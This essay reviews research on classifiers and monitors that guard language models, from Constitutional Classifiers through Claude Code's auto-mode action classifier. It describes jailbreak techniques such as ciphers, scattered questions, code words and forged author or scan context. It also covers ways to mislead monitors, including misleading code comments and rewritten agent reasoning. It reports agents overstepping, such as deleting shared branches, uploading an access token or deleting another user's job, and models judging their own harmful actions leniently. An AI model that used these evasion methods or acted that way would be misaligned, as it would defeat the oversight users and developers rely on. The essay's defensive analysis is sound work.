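*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. A person with no training in chemistry would need many correct and detailed answers to make a chemical weapon, so a jailbreak that works on most questions is far more dangerous than one that works on a single question.

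The system had two classifiers. The input classifier read the prompt and any earlier turns, and could block the request before the model answered. The output classifier read only the reply and updated its score after every token, so it could cut a reply off partway through.

Both classifiers learned from synthetic examples. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without safety training then wrote questions on these topics and answered them. The researchers translated and rephrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. Including the permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%.

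At each token t, the output classifier computes a number z_t, which the function σ converts into a probability that the finished reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply the first time this probability crosses a threshold, so in practice the highest value so far decides the outcome. Training on the highest value alone was unstable, because only one token in each reply then taught the classifier anything. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

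p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max σ(z_τ) over all τ ≤ t,

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. In a check on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifier stopped the reply too late to keep harmful information from the user in about 1.2% of cases.

The designers knew that an output-only filter can't judge a reply whose meaning depends on the prompt, so they trained the input classifier to block any attempt to establish a code or otherwise make the reply unreadable without the prompt. As long as the input classifier recognises these attempts, the output classifier only has to catch replies whose harm is evident without the prompt.

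### Robustness, refusals and cost in 2025

The best-known results come from two versions of the system. Red-teamers, people paid to attack it, worked on a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. No single jailbreak got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

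The second version used classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and a longer list of permitted topics. In automated tests, 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that this increase was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. False alarms were much more common on advanced chemistry, where the classifiers flagged 26% of questions from a graduate-level test.

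Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Over one week in February 2025, 339 participants who passed at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them obtained answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included using ciphers to get past the output classifier and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

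### Replies whose meaning lies in the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless-looking material so that the input classifier failed to recognise it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes in a way that could be understood only by reading the prompt. For example, a reply might look like cooking advice to a reader who hadn't seen the prompt give ordinary kitchen words a chemical meaning.

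When the meaning lies entirely in the prompt, an output-only classifier fails as the error bound in the first section predicts, and no amount of training would fix this.

But Cunningham and colleagues also remark that many disguises can be read without the prompt, such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that any computer can reverse. A harmful reply in Base64 contains all the information an output-only classifier needs to detect it. If the classifier misses it, better training could fix that, as could decoding replies before the classifier reads them. The paper doesn't report how many successful attacks produced replies that couldn't be understood without the prompt, so we can't tell how many of the old system's failures were unavoidable for an output-only classifier.

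### Scoring the reply within the conversation

The exchange classifier first reads the prompt and decides whether to block it, as an input classifier does. As the model writes its reply, the classifier reads the new tokens in batches and rescores the whole exchange up to that point. If x is the conversation and y₁…y_t is the reply so far, the old output classifier estimated P(H=1 | y₁…y_t), while the new one estimates P(H=1 | x, y₁…y_t).

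Reprocessing the conversation for every batch would take a lot of computation. Sharma and colleagues found that 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 607 of output. The exchange classifier avoids most of the repetition by storing its calculations on the conversation and processing only the new tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues didn't have to train a classifier specially for the new role, because their ordinary input classifier also worked well on exchanges. They expected it to help against both weaknesses. A model that reassembles a scattered question often produces text that resembles a cipher, and the classifier had already learned to block ciphers. A code word is also easier to spot when the classifier can see the prompt that defines it.

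### The red-team comparison

Red-teamers attacked both designs, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so that neither would seem more robust just because it refused more.

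Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. The rate fell by slightly more than half, from 18.7 per million queries to 8.8. Four of the 13 were universal, meaning they worked on all eight questions, and their discoverers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older system.

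These results are what one would expect if reading the prompt helps, but chance could easily have produced them. Suppose that both systems were equally hard to break and that each discovery was independent of the others. Any one of the 15 vulnerabilities would then turn up in the exchange classifier's tests with probability

p = 226 / (695 + 226) ≈ 0.245.

The probability that two or fewer of the 15 would do so is

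(1 − p)¹⁵ + 15p(1 − p)¹⁴ + 105p²(1 − p)¹³ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

A split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore arise about one time in four even if the new design were no better. The 95% interval for the new system's vulnerability rate runs from one twentieth of the old system's rate to twice that rate. The discoveries were probably not fully independent, since a red-teamer who finds one attack can adapt it into another, and such clusters make lopsided splits more likely.

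The universal jailbreaks are even weaker evidence. Four in 695,000 queries is 5.8 per million, and one in 226,000 is 4.4 per million, so the rates hardly differ. The comparison between 27 and 100 hours is also weak, because the 100 hours is one person's estimate of the time spent on one attack.

More data would narrow the interval but would not isolate the effect of letting the classifier see the prompt, because the two systems also differed in other ways. The exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 to judge replies, while the output-only classifier was a smaller model. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers are more robust, so part of any improvement may come from size.

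The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unimportant because they think the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. The 2025 results offer some support for this. Claude's own safety training reduced the success rate of sampled attacks only from 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Still, a more capable model may be better at following instructions to disguise its answer, which would have put the exchange classifier at a disadvantage.

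A cleaner experiment would run one classifier on the same replies twice, with and without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges suitable for this, but they used them only to compare classifiers that all read the exchange.

The refusal figures are more encouraging. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production queries, compared with 0.073% for the older system. As an earlier section described, guard models that read an alarming question sometimes flag a safe answer. If that had been a serious problem here, refusals should have gone up. Each figure comes from that system's first week after deployment, so changes in traffic could explain some of the difference between the two rates.

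### Two stages instead of one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues next split the work between two exchange classifiers. A small one screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second, which is built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and is roughly three times as large. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a check by the larger classifier, so the small one can be set to flag exchanges more readily. The system used less than a fifth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, although much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

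Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system over 569,000 queries, or 8.8 per million, the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. This time, Anthropic gave them sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000, and replaced four of the eight questions. If the sample questions and larger reward made the red-teamers more effective, the equal rates understate how robust the two-stage system was.

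No attack from the bounty programme got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

A disguised answer is less useful to an attacker if the model gets it wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer.

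Both disguises could be read without the prompt. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much ability a model loses when its answer makes sense only alongside the prompt, which is where the exchange classifier has its advantage. Swapping a few words for harmless ones might reduce the model's ability much less than writing in a cipher. Both attacks also scattered the question, and some of the errors may have occurred because the model struggled to piece it together.

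*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found similar variation across a wider range of attacks. Attacks with similar success rates caused very different losses of ability, and more capable models did not lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reaches the more worrying conclusion stated in its title. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect attackers to find disguises that preserve more of a model's ability.

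Such disguises would also make detection harder for an output-only classifier. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their output classifier did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones, and suggested this was because the unfamiliar ones had impaired the model's answers and made them look odd. A disguised answer that was fluent and accurate would have fewer such oddities for the classifier to detect.

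### Adding a probe of the model's internal values

The final system replaces the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As the guarded model processes each token, it computes a long list of internal values, ψ_t. The probe multiplies these by learned weights W and adds a constant b:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b.

This costs almost nothing because the model has already computed ψ_t. Like AERIC, the monitor tested on DiaSafety, the probe is not output-only.

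Each label used to train the probe applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate that paragraph as half suspicious. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is that average. Training then concentrates on the passages that the probe already scores as suspicious and gives little weight to the harmless opening.

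The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and the system combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers find the model's internal values much harder to manipulate than its replies, though a text that misleads the model also affects those values and could cause correlated failures. On the recorded red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than either alone. However, those attacks were recorded beforehand, so nobody had designed them to fool the combination.

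The live red-teaming of the complete system is a better test. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, and they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The last column of the table shows the result of the calculation above for each newer system, again assuming that discoveries are independent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative computation | Production queries refused | Chance of a split this favourable against the 2025 design |
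|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output-only classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% | – |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% | 25% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 11% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 15% |

None of the three results is convincing alone. The newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a split that favourable would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer systems are harder to break, but weaker evidence that reading the prompt is the reason, because they also used newer models and one added a probe.

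The reduction in computation is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that earlier figure was an increase in refusals on a small sample, for a version that covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the 2025 design, it refused 0.073% of production queries. The drop from that rate is about a third, and the two systems before the final one refused slightly less than it does.

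### Attacks and additions since January 2026

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. They don't specify in the abstract which generation of the classifiers they attacked. The attack triggers many flags while it runs, so they recommend monitoring across many interactions as well as within each one. An exchange classifier has no access to a user's earlier, separate conversations, so it would treat each attempt as new.

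Anthropic has since added stricter filters to its most capable public models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, according to its system card (Anthropic, 2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade at first but soon received a normal answer.

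Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that an updated classifier blocked a particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Developers can train a classifier against a technique they already know, so this figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier would handle a new one.

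*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newest addition, which uses even more context. Anthropic has used the method since June and announced it in October. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment requires only a few extra tokens. It includes a priority score for human review. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it is better suited to finding misuse than to blocking a particular answer.

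On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss. Self-assessment is also more likely than a separate monitor to fail when Claude does, because a jailbreak that gets Claude to help may also lead it to rate the conversation as safe.

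## Whether a reviewer judges better without the author's context

Claude assessing its own conversations is the extreme case of a monitor that shares the model's context. How much a monitor gains from working without that context depends on how often sharing it causes the model and the monitor to fail together.

### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose something in the conversation misleads a model into producing a harmful output in 5% of cases. The share of all cases in which harm gets past the monitor is

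P(model misled) × P(monitor misses | model misled).

Suppose a model produces a harmful output in 5% of cases. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful outputs regardless of their cause, 0.5% of all cases end in an undetected harmful output, or 50 in 10,000. If the text that misled the model also misleads the monitor, so that it misses 60% of these outputs, the rate rises to 3%, or 300 in 10,000.

Ordinary testing can easily fail to reveal the difference. Developers often test a monitor on harmful examples that people or other models wrote. Those examples don't include the text that misled the model, so the test gives a miss rate of 10%. Measuring the 60% rate requires showing the monitor outputs from a model that was actually misled, along with the text that misled it.

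Hiding the context has its own cost, which grows with q, the share of harmful outputs whose harm depends on context. If an output-only monitor misses all of these and 10% of the rest, then

miss rate = q + 0.1(1 − q).

This stays below 60% until q reaches about 56%. If the context-reading monitor misses 20%, hiding the context reduces misses only when q is below about 11%. An operator therefore needs to know both how badly the context misleads the monitor and how much harm depends on the context.

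As the first section noted, planted instructions, persuasive explanations and length can all mislead a monitor. Context can also make a monitor too lenient by presenting the work as the monitor's own. The most informative experiments keep the output fixed and change only the text around it.

### Planted instructions and reassuring claims

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, come closest to measuring the second probability in the formula. They planted comments in software projects to induce coding models to write insecure patches (proposed changes to a program). They kept only the patches that followed the planted comments, so the model had been misled in every case, and asked the same model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch in the conversation where it wrote the patch as in a fresh context. If the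 fresh reviewer missed 10% of insecure patches, a fivefold increase would let harm through in 2.5% of cases instead of 0.5%.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planted comments, because a model in the original conversation may also go easy on its own patch. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* by giving eight models fixed code samples in three programming languages. They varied only the stated seniority of the code's author, the wording of the task, or the verdict of an earlier analysis. Every model changed some of its verdicts. The researchers measured susceptibility by how far recall and the false-alarm rate moved between reassuring and alarming versions. Susceptibility averaged 33.2% for the task's wording, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's seniority.

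Recall and false alarms moved by nearly equal amounts. The context changed how often models flagged code, but didn't help them distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. Some models that switched their verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" still couldn't identify the flaw.

An operator could correct a constant shift by changing the threshold, but an attacker who controls the context can choose the shift. In a simulated code-review system, forged information about the author and an earlier scan made a model miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected. Instructions to ignore such information didn't prevent this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a similar result by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which crafted descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. Cruder descriptions sometimes backfired by making the reviewers suspicious.

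Hiding the author's context would remove claims about who wrote the code and what an earlier scan found. The largest effect that Shahriar and colleagues measured would remain, because it came from the wording of the task, which is chosen by whoever writes the monitor's instructions.

### The author's explanations

A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning sees the author's account of what happened. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), nine models judged whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks in 800 recorded runs. The researchers kept the agents' actions and screenshots fixed and rewrote only the reasoning. In one run, the agent chose 31 March as a hotel check-in date when the user wanted 30 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the run a failure when it read the original reasoning, but a success when it read a rewritten version with the claim that the site had confirmed the correct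 date.

Adding invented claims of progress to the agent's reasoning raised the share of failed runs that two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, marked as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident style, with no new claims, typically raised the share by 5 to 10 points. Judges that were better at interpreting the screenshots, such as o4-mini, were less affected. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18.

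Removing the reasoning closes this route completely, but it also made the judges worse at recognising real successes. For o4-mini, recall on successful runs fell by about 13 points. The agents' original reasoning had apparently helped the judges understand what the actions were for. Without the reasoning, a monitor for harmful actions might similarly miss fewer of them when the reasoning is deceptive but raise more false alarms when it is honest. The judges in this experiment still saw the task and the screenshots, which an output-only monitor would not.

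### Work the reviewer takes for its own

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether models judge their own work more leniently. They asked models to rate patches for real software problems and ran tests to see whether each patch worked. In a fresh context, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when a model rated a patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, and 0.92 when it rated the patch in the next turn. This means the model ranked a failing patch above a working one in about 1% of pairs in a fresh context and 8% to 11% of pairs in the original conversation.

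Some individual ratings changed much more. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference. The effect depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was usually weak or absent when another model had written the patch. However, seven of the ten models gave harsher average ratings to ethical essays they had not written when the essays appeared as their own work. A developer who tests a monitor only on prepared examples could therefore conclude that it doesn't favour its own work.

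Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer and let the model continue. Tsui then compared how often it reached the correct result:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer / accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that lacked special training in step-by-step reasoning. At this rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from 28% of the same errors in its own answers.

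Those models had no instruction to review their answers, so we can't infer from the figure how a monitor would perform. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Much of the problem may therefore disappear once something prompts the model to review its answer, even with the original context present.

Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which is less encouraging for fresh-context review than the 64.5% figure. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise these mistakes, and a fresh context can't supply it.

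### Fresh sessions, with and without the request

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the remedy of pasting finished work into a new session and asking for a review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the original session or in a new one that contained only the finished piece.

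The fresh review had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a first review in the original session, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session had an F1 of 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh review.

The paper's first version also claimed a clear advantage over the first review in the original session. Song dropped that claim after excluding a run whose records might not have been genuine model output. The advantage would have remained significant with the run included. Language is another problem, because the fresh sessions mostly produced English reviews and the original sessions produced Korean ones, but the automatic scoring compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors.

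Song's data also include a comparison much closer to the choice between an output-only monitor and an exchange classifier, because some fresh sessions contained the original request along with the finished piece. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), added three reviewers from other developers and tested each with and without the request.

| Reviewer in a fresh session | F1, request and finished piece | F1, finished piece alone |
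|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

Three of the four reviewers scored higher without the request, but the evidence is weak. Claude's difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057), and Song didn't test the other differences for significance. Gemini Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

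The planted errors also favour the reviewer that sees less, because a wrong number or a contradiction is visible in the finished piece and the request adds little. Even for omissions, where the request might be expected to help, Claude found 19% of the planted ones without it and 13% with it, a difference of about five detections in 90 reviews. These results don't show how the reviewers would handle a piece that is flawless in itself but isn't what the user asked for.

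### Distraction by length

Transcripts of coding agents can exceed 500,000 tokens, most of them routine. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, report that frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. Training on such transcripts helped modestly, but they think the gains were probably specific to the test.

Long transcripts can also cause false alarms. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones when transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens. The researchers had lengthened the transcripts artificially, and all of them came from one bank-transfer task.

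Some monitors handle long sessions much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. In another condition, no single transcript contained evidence that could settle the question, and accuracy stayed at about 50% at every length. Shortening the context can't help in that case, because the necessary information is missing.

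*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of length from the effect of having any extra text. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching for documents and adding them to the user's question before the model answers. The researchers showed five guard models the same question and reply, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages.

The passages changed the verdict on the reply in an average of 8.4% of cases. The researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. If that sample is typical, the passages turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in about 5.4% of cases and did the reverse in 3.0%, so accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points. Adding one passage caused most of the changes and adding more caused few others, so length was probably not the main cause. For four of the five guards, passages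 related to the question were slightly more disruptive than random ones.

An output-only monitor would not see these passages or most of a long transcript. This helps less when the output is also long, as when an agent writes a large program.

### Fingerprint examiners and case information

Forensic scientists have faced a similar question about human examiners. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each examiner unknowingly re-examined a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match about five years earlier. The researchers described each pair as the one that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but told the examiners to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said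 that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one again declared a match.

The experiment had only five participants and no control group to show how often examiners change their minds anyway. Dror and Charlton added controls in a second study, in which six examiners each judged eight pairs from their own past cases. Four of the six changed at least one decision, but some of the changes involved prints that came with no case information, so context does not explain all of the inconsistency.

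Forensic scientists responded by separating task-relevant information from task-irrelevant information. In 2015, the US National Commission on Forensic Science described information as task-relevant if an examiner needs it to draw a conclusion from the evidence by an accepted method. The surface a fingerprint was left on is relevant because it can distort the print, but a suspect's confession is irrelevant. By this standard, the user's question is task-relevant for a monitor judging the output "Yes, that is a good option", but a senior engineer's approval of the answer is not.

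Fingerprint examination differs from output monitoring in several ways. An examiner can decide if two prints came from the same finger without knowing the rest of the case, but whether a reply is harmful often depends on the rest of the conversation. A laboratory can also have someone withhold a confession from the examiner and pass on details about the surface the print was left on. This is harder in a chat, where one message may contain both the question the monitor needs and a jailbreak that would mislead it. Finally, an attacker may write a prompt to deceive the monitor, whereas case files aren't usually written to deceive the examiner.

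An operator can run one copy of a monitor on the output alone and another on the full conversation, then compare the verdicts. This is an advantage over human reviewers, because an examiner who has heard about a confession can't forget it.

### Text inside the output and shared blind spots

An output-only monitor can't see the conversation, but it still reads whatever the model writes into the output, such as code comments claiming that someone has checked the program. *Trusting the Tool* describes an attack called ALIBI, which used false safety claims in code comments, including invented reports from security tools, to get past monitors. Separating the code from its comments was a better defence than telling the monitor to distrust the comments. However, the paper also cites a test by Thornton on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

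Software can remove comments from a program without changing what the program does, but it can't filter an ordinary reply this way, because a reassuring sentence may be part of the answer as well as an attempt to influence the monitor.

Models can also share blind spots without sharing any context. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. If all three have equally variable errors and an average correlation ρ of 0.77, then averaging their forecasts leaves

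(1 + 2ρ) / 3 ≈ 85%

of the variance of a single model's errors. With independent errors, it would leave 33%. Some of the correlation is probably inherent in forecasting, because an event that nobody expected gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

A monitor from another developer may share fewer of the monitored model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. The most capable monitor available may therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them in cases where the monitored model also fails.

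Song directly tested whether adding a second developer's model improves review. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, each in a fresh session with only the finished piece, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two developers' models.

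The two models tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of the 150 errors (86), but 69% of the 94 that Claude had missed (65). Similar training could explain this, but so could the fact that some errors are harder for any reviewer to find.

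## Claude Code's action monitor, which reads the user but not the agent

An operator can show a monitor only part of a conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Its monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not what the agent wrote about those actions or what it read while working.

Anthropic launched the monitor as part of "auto mode" on 24 March 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It was optional at first, and by default Claude Code still asked the user to approve each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time people pay less attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the requests by switching off all the checks or by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off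 environment that someone must reconfigure for each new capability. In auto mode, a model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier decides what to approve.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, or it may misjudge what an action affects. A prompt injection may have redirected it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see this last case in practice. The company tuned the classifier on the first two because it had examples of them from its own staff's sessions. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, the agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

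### One command on its way to a verdict

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review those through version control. Auto mode still applies the user's permission rules but suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. The classifier, which at first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the launch of helper agents.

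In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Under auto mode, the classifier would receive the user's message, the command that listed the jobs and the command to delete the job the agent picked, but not the list itself.

The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the command, the second stage runs the same model on the same input, but has it reason in writing before it decides. The model compares the command with more than twenty block rules, one of which covers jobs the agent didn't create, then checks for exceptions and for the user's consent. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The user never named abc123,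 so the classifier should block the command.

The agent then receives the refusal and the reason for it, with an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Here it could ask the user which job to cancel. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed.

### What Anthropic removes, and why

Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent about to delete abc123 might write that the job definitely belongs to the user, and a classifier that read this might allow the deletion. For the same reason, Anthropic removes the descriptions that the agent attaches to its tool calls, leaving only what the computer will execute. In the previous section's experiments, rewritten reasoning changed judges' verdicts on identical actions, which suggests that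 the concern about persuasion is justified.

The classifier isn't shown tool results because hostile text usually enters a session through them, and withholding them makes it less likely that the same text will mislead both the agent and its monitor. If a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation" and the agent obeys, the classifier never reads the file. Anthropic argues that it doesn't need to, since sending secrets to an outside address goes against the user's intent whatever prompted it. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an injection. An injection therefore has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and produce an action that looks acceptable to the classifier.

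The separation isn't complete, because a command can contain text that the agent composed, such as comments in a program. Misleading comments have fooled some code reviewers. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, also lists the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent, as an input. If that is right, anyone who can edit this file can add text that the classifier reads.

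Helper agents create another gap because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the helper's session, so any delegated task appears to have the user's consent. Anthropic therefore has the classifier review the task before the handover, while it is still recognisable as the main agent's own choice. The classifier also reviews the helper's actions before the results go back to the main agent, in case something the helper read redirected it partway through.

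### The three views Anthropic compared

Anthropic didn't settle on this view by reasoning alone. It also tried giving the classifier more and giving it less.

| What the classifier read | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| User messages, tool calls, the agent's messages and tool results | Worse performance on overeager actions |
| Tool calls only | Lowest miss rate, but blocked actions that users had plainly requested |
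| User messages and tool calls | The view it deployed |

Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, so we can't tell how large the differences were or whether chance could explain them. Its published results cover only 52 overeager actions. If the comparison used the same ones, each would change the miss rate by about two percentage points.

An ideal monitor would do at least as well with the full transcript, so if the drop in performance is real, the classifier must have used the extra material badly. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. If length is the problem, a better long-context model or a summary might solve it. But a summary might not solve the framing problem, because a persuasive agent could also persuade whoever writes the summary.

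Anthropic also reports the agent's messages and the tool results as a single addition, although the messages contain the agent's arguments for its actions and the results contain facts, such as who owns abc123, mixed with whatever hostile text the agent has come across. A version of the monitor that saw the tool results but not the agent's messages would have shown whether those facts are worth the risk from the hostile text.

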